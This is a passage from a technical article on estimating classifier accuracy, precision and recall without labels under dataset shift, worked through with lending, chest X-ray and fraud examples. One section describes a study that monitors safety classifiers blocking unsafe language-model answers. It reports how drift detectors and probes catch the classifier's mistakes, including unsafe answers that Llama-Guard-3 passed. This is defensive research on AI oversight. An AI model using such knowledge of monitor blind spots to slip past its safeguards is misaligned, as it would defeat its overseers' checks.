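| Extended DoC | 0.4, 3.6 | 0.8, 15.5 | 1.1, 14.6 |

CBPE's precision estimates are off by 47 points even on a network's own collection, where the hospital hasn't changed, because this comparison used the networks' raw scores for CBPE, whereas the other methods used labelled images to set their cut-offs and corrections. CBPE requires calibrated scores. If the scores had been calibrated so that each one equalled the share of positives among images given that score, CBPE's precision estimates would have been right on average when there was no shift.

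In preliminary tests, Flühmann and colleagues found that ordinary temperature scaling left calibration almost unchanged. Using a separate temperature for each class reduced the calibration error substantially but did not consistently improve the estimates. This does not rule out a link between calibration error and estimation error, because averaging the calibration error over all images can hide it. If a network flags few images, recalibration can lower the overall calibration error while the scores of the flagged images, which determine the precision estimate, stay wrong. They did not report results for isotonic regression or histogram binning, or test PAPE.

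At other hospitals, even the best method's estimates were off by about 15 points for precision and 14 for F1, which is too large an error for most clinical decisions.

### Artificial shifts in the X-rays

Flühmann and colleagues then created two shifts, using the networks that detect fluid around the lungs. First they added white bars to the sides of some images as a clue to the diagnosis. The clue was right in 80% of the training images, meaning that sick patients had bars and healthy ones did not. They then varied that share from 0% to 100% in test sets of 1,000 images. As the clue became less reliable, the network's accuracy fell. All the estimates fell too, but by too little, and they were too low when the clue was right more often than in training.

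The paper calls this a covariate shift, but it also changes the probability of disease for a given image. If a doctor would put that probability at 50% for an X-ray without the bars, then with the bars it is 80% in the training mix, but only 20% in a test set where the clue is right a fifth of the time. No density ratio could correct for that change, so PAPE would probably have failed too.

The second experiment changed the share of sick patients from its starting value of 38% to values between 5% and 95%. The original and extended versions of ATC and DoC gave estimates very close to the true values at 38%, but they became less accurate as the share moved away from it. CBPE was accurate only where the calibration error was low. A change in the share of sick patients is label shift, which changes the chance of disease that a given score indicates. If a score of 0.8 is calibrated at 38%, Bayes'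 rule gives the same image a 26% chance of disease when only 5% of patients are sick.

No method estimated all the metrics well. The original ATC and DoC gave good estimates of recall and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly classified as healthy) because these metrics stay the same under label shift and the methods' estimates barely changed. Their estimates of precision and F1 were poor. The methods based on the confusion matrix estimated precision and F1 more accurately, though still with large errors, but their estimates of recall and specificity changed when the true values did not.

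### Safety classifiers for language models

Some companies use a classifier to check a language model's answers and block the unsafe ones. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) estimate how often such a classifier's verdicts agree with the company's written policy. They train a small model, called a probe, on the classifier's internal state to predict whether each verdict is correct, and calibrate its output with Platt scaling. On new data of the same kind, the calibration error was 1.1 to 1.4 points. The reference labels came from another language model applying the policy, and they matched human labels in 92–93% of cases.

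The method averages the calibrated probabilities separately for each verdict. The average over blocked answers estimates precision, the share of them that deserved blocking. The average over passed answers estimates the share that deserved to pass. Combining the two averages, weighted by the number of answers in each group, gives an estimate of the overall rate of agreement. CBPE uses the same calculation.

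Calibrating each verdict separately matters because a single calibration map can hide errors in the smaller group. Suppose that at some score 90% of the verdicts are "safe", and that 95% of the safe verdicts and 75% of the "unsafe" ones are correct. A single map would give 93% for both, which is 2 points too low for the safe verdicts and 18 points too high for the unsafe ones.

To test the effect of changing traffic, they introduced ten kinds of harmful content that were new to the probes, one at a time, raising each one's share of the traffic from zero to 30% in ten separate runs. Their monitor, which counts verdicts with a low estimated probability of being correct, raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new content had reached 11.5% of the traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs in which the traffic didn't change. A standard drift detector applied to the classifier's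 raw scores detected all 100 changes slightly later, at 13.4%, with no false alarms.

An alarm based on ATC went off in all 90 unchanged runs. In the data used to set ATC's cut-off, 6.1% of cases fell below it, compared with 7.3% in later traffic of the same kind. This gap of 1.2 percentage points would hardly matter in an accuracy estimate, but it is enough to trigger an alarm that adds up small differences over 19,000 cases.

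These results show that the estimated probabilities fall when unfamiliar harmful content arrives, but not whether the averages stay accurate, because Sandoval and Topcu don't compare them with the true rate of agreement during the change. They say that a map fitted before a shift may not stay calibrated after it, so they label new cases and refit the probes after each alarm. In a further test, they introduced several kinds of content in succession and reset the monitor after each repair. Two of the later kinds raised no alarm.

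The study also shows how much information a score can leave out. On one dataset, probes that used the internal state caught 70% of the unsafe answers that the classifier Llama-Guard-3 had passed, compared with 22% for probes that used only its score. The score-only probes missed more because the classifier had assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes.

### Other methods and language models

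Rankings from one field may not carry over to another. COT was among the worst methods in the census study, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that a related transport method was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes. Most of the transport method's errors were below 10 points. The paper proposed this method itself, just as the X-ray study proposed the extended ATC and the census study proposed PAPE.

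*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives a reason not to expect any one method to remain the best. It proves that calibrating scores, estimating the share of positives and estimating accuracy are equivalent problems under dataset shift, meaning that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. For example, the accuracy among flagged cases with a particular score is also the share of positives at that score. In the paper's experiments, methods adapted from one problem to another were often competitive with specialised ones and sometimes better.

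Language models can state how confident they are in an answer, so a team could average their stated confidence to estimate accuracy. That confidence must first be calibrated, and recent studies have measured whether it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that several had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the score of a calibrated guesser who picks one of four options at random and always states 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Raw stated confidence like this would give poor accuracy estimates, but labelled data can improve it. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of three models and found that it improved calibration.

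A map of this kind may become inaccurate if the questions change. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If hard questions became more common after the map was fitted, average confidence could overestimate accuracy, as CBPE does for the lender.

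## What unlabelled data cannot reveal, and what a few labels add

PAPE estimates the lender's accuracy correctly, at 72%, because self-employed applicants with a given score still default as often as before. Nothing in the new applications confirms this. Suppose the campaign had instead attracted traders who default half the time, whichever score they get:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
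| Reference data and new applications | Same | Same |
| Default rate, self-employed scored 0.8 | 70% | 50% |
| Default rate, self-employed scored 0.2 | 30% | 50% |
| PAPE's estimate of accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| True accuracy | 72% | 54% |

Any method that uses only the reference data and the unlabelled applications gets the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same estimate in both and is wrong in at least one. An estimate of 63% would be off by 9 points in each world, and any other estimate would be off by more in one of them. If the default rates could be anything, the true accuracy could lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, and no method could guarantee an error below 50 points. More unlabelled applications wouldn't help, because they would look the same in both worlds.

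### The formal results

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves that, even with unlimited reference data and production inputs, a method can determine the accuracy of every possible classifier only if its assumptions leave a single possible P(Y | x) in production. If two remain, a classifier can predict "negative" wherever positives are more likely under the first than under the second, and "positive" wherever they are less likely. Its error rate is then higher under the first than under the second, so the method cannot determine the classifier's accuracy.

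Knowing the accuracy of every possible classifier requires knowing P(Y | x), but knowing the accuracy of one particular classifier may not. In the recession example, the lender could know that its accuracy was still 80% without knowing how far default rates had risen, as long as the rise was the same at both scores.

An older paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), concerns learning a classifier rather than evaluating one. In its example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line, with the labelled cases on the odd-numbered points and the new cases on the even-numbered ones. The two sets are close by a standard measure of distance, and covariate shift holds trivially because no input occurs in both. But the new cases could all be positive or all be negative. Any classifier's error rates under these two possibilities add up to 100%,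 so whatever an algorithm learns, its error rate is at least 50% under one of them. An evaluator likewise can't tell from this data whether a classifier that flags every case is always right or always wrong on the new cases.

These theorems rely on there being no overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing points a tiny probability would change nothing important. They also argue that when hardly any input occurs twice, almost any pattern of labels is compatible with covariate shift. A lender with dozens of features rarely sees two identical applicants, so it must also assume that similar applicants default at similar rates to learn anything about new applicants from old ones.

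Reweighting can make the estimate less accurate. If the new self-employed applicants defaulted at rates of 80% and 20%, the true accuracy would be 81%. CBPE's estimate of 80% would be 1 point too low, while PAPE's estimate of 72% would be 9 points too low.

### Fraud that looks like ordinary spending

Concept shift is the clearest example of two worlds with the same unlabelled data but different classifier performance. Suppose a bank's classifier flags 100 of 10,000 payments, each with a score of 0.9, and passes the other 9,900, each with a score of 0.001. If the scores are calibrated, about 90 of the flagged payments and 10 of the passed ones are fraudulent, so recall is 90%. Then fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary shoppers, and 100 more of the passed payments become fraudulent. True recall falls to 45%, but CBPE and PAPE still estimate 90%. Accuracy drops by only 1 percentage point.

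If the imitation is perfect, it can't be detected from the unlabelled payments. Imperfect imitation might set off a drift detector, but a change in honest customers' habits could set off the same alarm. Kivimäki and colleagues give recommender systems as another typical setting, because their recommendations change how users behave.

### Correcting scores for a new share of positives

Label shift also changes P(Y | x), but in a way that unlabelled data can reveal if the lender is willing to assume that nothing else has changed. Suppose the lender looks only at the scores, and the share of applicants it flags falls from 50% to 32%. In the reference data the model flagged 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers. Under label shift those two rates stay the same, so the new share of defaulters, π, satisfies

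0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.32

which gives π = 20%. Bayes' rule then corrects each score s for the change from the old share:

corrected odds = s / (1 − s) × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

The odds at a score of 0.8 fall from 4 to 1, so the corrected score is 0.5. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.059. The alternative explanation is that the default rate at each score has stayed the same and high scores have simply become rarer. The two explanations lead to different estimates:

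| Metric | Label shift, corrected scores | Default rates unchanged, original scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who default | 20% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 65.3% |
| F1 | 61.5% | 71.9% |

Both columns fit the scores perfectly, so choosing between them requires information from outside the data. A doctor in an epidemic, for example, has good reason to choose the first. The correction also amplifies noise. With 2,000 applicants, a standard error of 1 percentage point in the flagged share becomes 1.7 points in the estimated share of defaulters.

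Accuracy is the same in both columns, which contradicts a detail in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The paper builds a similar example from two normal distributions and says that covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for every classifier. The last step of its derivation has a sign error. The two error rates are equal when the classes are equally common in the reference data and the threshold is midway between them. They differ for most other thresholds, so the example still serves its purpose.

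Inputs other than the score can sometimes rule out pure label shift. In the lender's reference data, half the defaulters and half the repayers are self-employed, so under pure label shift the self-employed share would stay at 50% whatever happened to the default rate. A rise to 90% would mean that something else had changed too. Unlabelled inputs can't rule out covariate shift in this way, because any new mix of inputs that occur in the reference data is compatible with an unchanged P(Y | x).

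### Variables that nobody recorded

A covariate shift can be a concept shift in the lender's data if the data omits the variable that shifted. Suppose some applicants already have a loan elsewhere, which the application form doesn't ask about. Among self-employed reference applicants scored 0.2, 20% have such a loan. Of those, 70% default, compared with 20% of the others, which gives the group its 30% default rate. If 60% of the new self-employed applicants with that score have a loan elsewhere, their default rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%.

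Borrowers with the same debts behave as they did before, so density ratios would correct the estimate if the form had included a question about other loans. Without that question, PAPE estimates accuracy at 72% when it is actually 63%. The lender gets a warning only if having a second loan is correlated with something the form does record, such as the amount requested, and reweighting on that field would usually correct only part of the error.

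### Labels that exist only for approved loans

Many lenders have reference labels only for the applicants they approved. Ulichney and Coston's correction gives more weight to approved applicants of types the lender rarely approved. It works only if the recorded inputs include everything relevant to default that affected approval, so it fails if loan officers also relied on interviews. For example, if officers approved half of a group of applicants with identical records, and 10% of those approved defaulted while 30% of those rejected would have, the group's default rate is 20%. The rate among the labelled applicants is 10%, and reweighting doesn't change it because applicants with identical records get the same weight. Without an assumption about the rejected half, the group's rate could be anything from 5% to 55%.

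This error exists even if the applicants never change, so comparing old inputs with new ones can't reveal it. The lender's records are more useful because they show how many applicants have no label. If the lender then abolished the interviews and approved everyone in the group, defaults per approved loan would double without any change in the applications.

### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

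A small random sample of production labels removes the need to know which of these changes has happened. Let z again be the estimated probability that a decision is correct, and let *correct* be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The corrected estimate is

average z over all production cases + average of (correct − z) over the labelled cases

In a random sample, the expected value of the second average is the realised accuracy minus the average z, both taken over all production cases. Adding the first average cancels the average z, so the estimate is unbiased under any shift, however bad the scores are. The only condition on z is that the lender did not use the same labels to fit its calibration map.

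Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) apply it to classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, using the model's own confidence as z. They point out that for an average it is the same as prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* to get valid confidence intervals from a few labels and many machine predictions.

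If the lender labels 100 new applicants in the first world, about 72 decisions will be correct. The average of correct − z is then −8 points, and the corrected estimate is 80% − 8% = 72%. In the second world, the same procedure gives about 54%. Every decision here has z = 0.8, so the scores add nothing and the corrected estimate is just the share of correct decisions in the sample.

Scores help when z varies and the variation is informative. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 80%, with half its decisions at a calibrated confidence of 0.99 and half at 0.61. Counting correct decisions has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per label. The corrected estimate has a variance of

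0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.124

per label, provided the window is much larger than the sample. To reach a standard error of 2 points, the lender needs 310 labels instead of 400, a saving of about 23%.

### When the scores are misleading

Bad scores can't bias the corrected estimate, but they can make it noisier. If a shift left both groups of decisions 80% correct, the difference between 0.99 and 0.61 would only add noise. The variance would rise to 0.196, and the lender would need 23% more labels than if it had ignored the scores. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and fixes it with a tuning factor λ, which multiplies z in both averages. Setting λ = 0 ignores the scores, and setting λ = 1 gives the formula above. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

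With the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of counting correct decisions, where ρ is the correlation between z and *correct*. In the example ρ² is 0.23, so the variance falls by 23%. A tenfold reduction would need a correlation of about 0.95, which means the scores would have to predict almost exactly which decisions are wrong. Choosing λ from the same labels introduces a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

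An unbiased estimate from a small labelled sample can still be far from the true value, so a small sample is much more useful for catching a large failure than for improving a good estimate. With 30 labels, the standard error in the example is 6.4 points. PAPE's typical error in the census study was about 0.7 points after the rough correction for chance, and matching that would take about 2,500 labels. But on the student data from new schools, CBPE overestimated accuracy by 31.6 points. A sample of 100 labels would have exposed the problem, since its standard error is about 5 points.

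Rare positives need far more labels. In the fraud example, 110 of the 9,900 passed payments are fraudulent. A random sample of 200 passed payments contains about two of them on average and has an 11% chance of containing none.

### Choosing which cases to label

The lender can do better by labelling more of the uncertain cases and weighting the results to compensate. In the example, the decisions at 0.61 vary much more than those at 0.99, so the best allocation gives 83% of the labels to the decisions at 0.61. This reduces the variance per label by 46%, to 0.086. Fogliato and colleagues tested stratified sampling, which fixes the number of labels for each group of similar cases, on image classifiers. It needed as many labels as simple random sampling on one dataset, about a fifth as many on another and a tenth as many on a third dataset. Once they had stratified the sample, the difference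 estimator added little.

This strategy depends more heavily on the scores, so its estimate becomes less precise if confident decisions start to go wrong. If a shift reduced the accuracy of the 0.99 group to 80%, the estimate would still be unbiased, but with only 17% of the labels in that group, its variance would be 0.308, 48% higher than with a simple random sample.

In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) estimated the average loss of models on four tabular and two image datasets, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. On the image data, an established method that selects cases by their expected loss did worse than random sampling, probably because it predicted the loss poorly. Their own method uses a second model's predictions both to choose the cases and to correct the estimate. As a safeguard, it gives every case some chance of selection.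 It had lower errors than random sampling in all but one setting, where the two were about equal.

Other recent work automates these choices. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes a method for learning from the data how many labels to collect at each level of uncertainty. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to divide a single budget between human labels and several predictors with different costs.

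### Getting more from each label by assuming more

Semi-supervised evaluation treats the production scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for positives and one for negatives, and uses a few labels to help work out which is which. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) estimated whole precision–recall curves from as few as 10 labels. When one digit classifier's scores didn't fit the assumed distribution shapes, the estimate was biased but still better than using 100 labels alone.

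*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) fits more flexible shapes to the scores of several classifiers at once. With 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled cases from areas such as hospital records and online comments, the errors in its performance estimates were 5.1 times smaller than with the labels alone. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching this with labels alone would take roughly 26 times as many. The gain is far larger than the 23% in the earlier example, but it depends on the mixture model being right. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so the labels must come from production, not from old reference data.

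In *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020) reweight an outdated labelled test set to resemble production and add small batches of production labels. They report needing 80–100% fewer new labels for the same error, where 100% means that reweighting the old labels was enough. For their credit-card and bank data, they created the shift by changing the mix of one recorded feature, so covariate shift held by design.

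### Obtaining a random sample

The guarantee also depends on how the lender collects and uses the labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If the lender recalculated the interval after every label and stopped at the first bad result, it would raise false alarms more often than the stated 5%.

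A radiologist can label a random set of X-rays in an afternoon, but the lender can learn whether flagged applicants would default only by lending to some of them. Its random sample therefore has to include applicants the model would reject, and the lender must bear the losses. Under its 12-month rule, the complete results would take a year, and the mix of applicants may have changed again by then.
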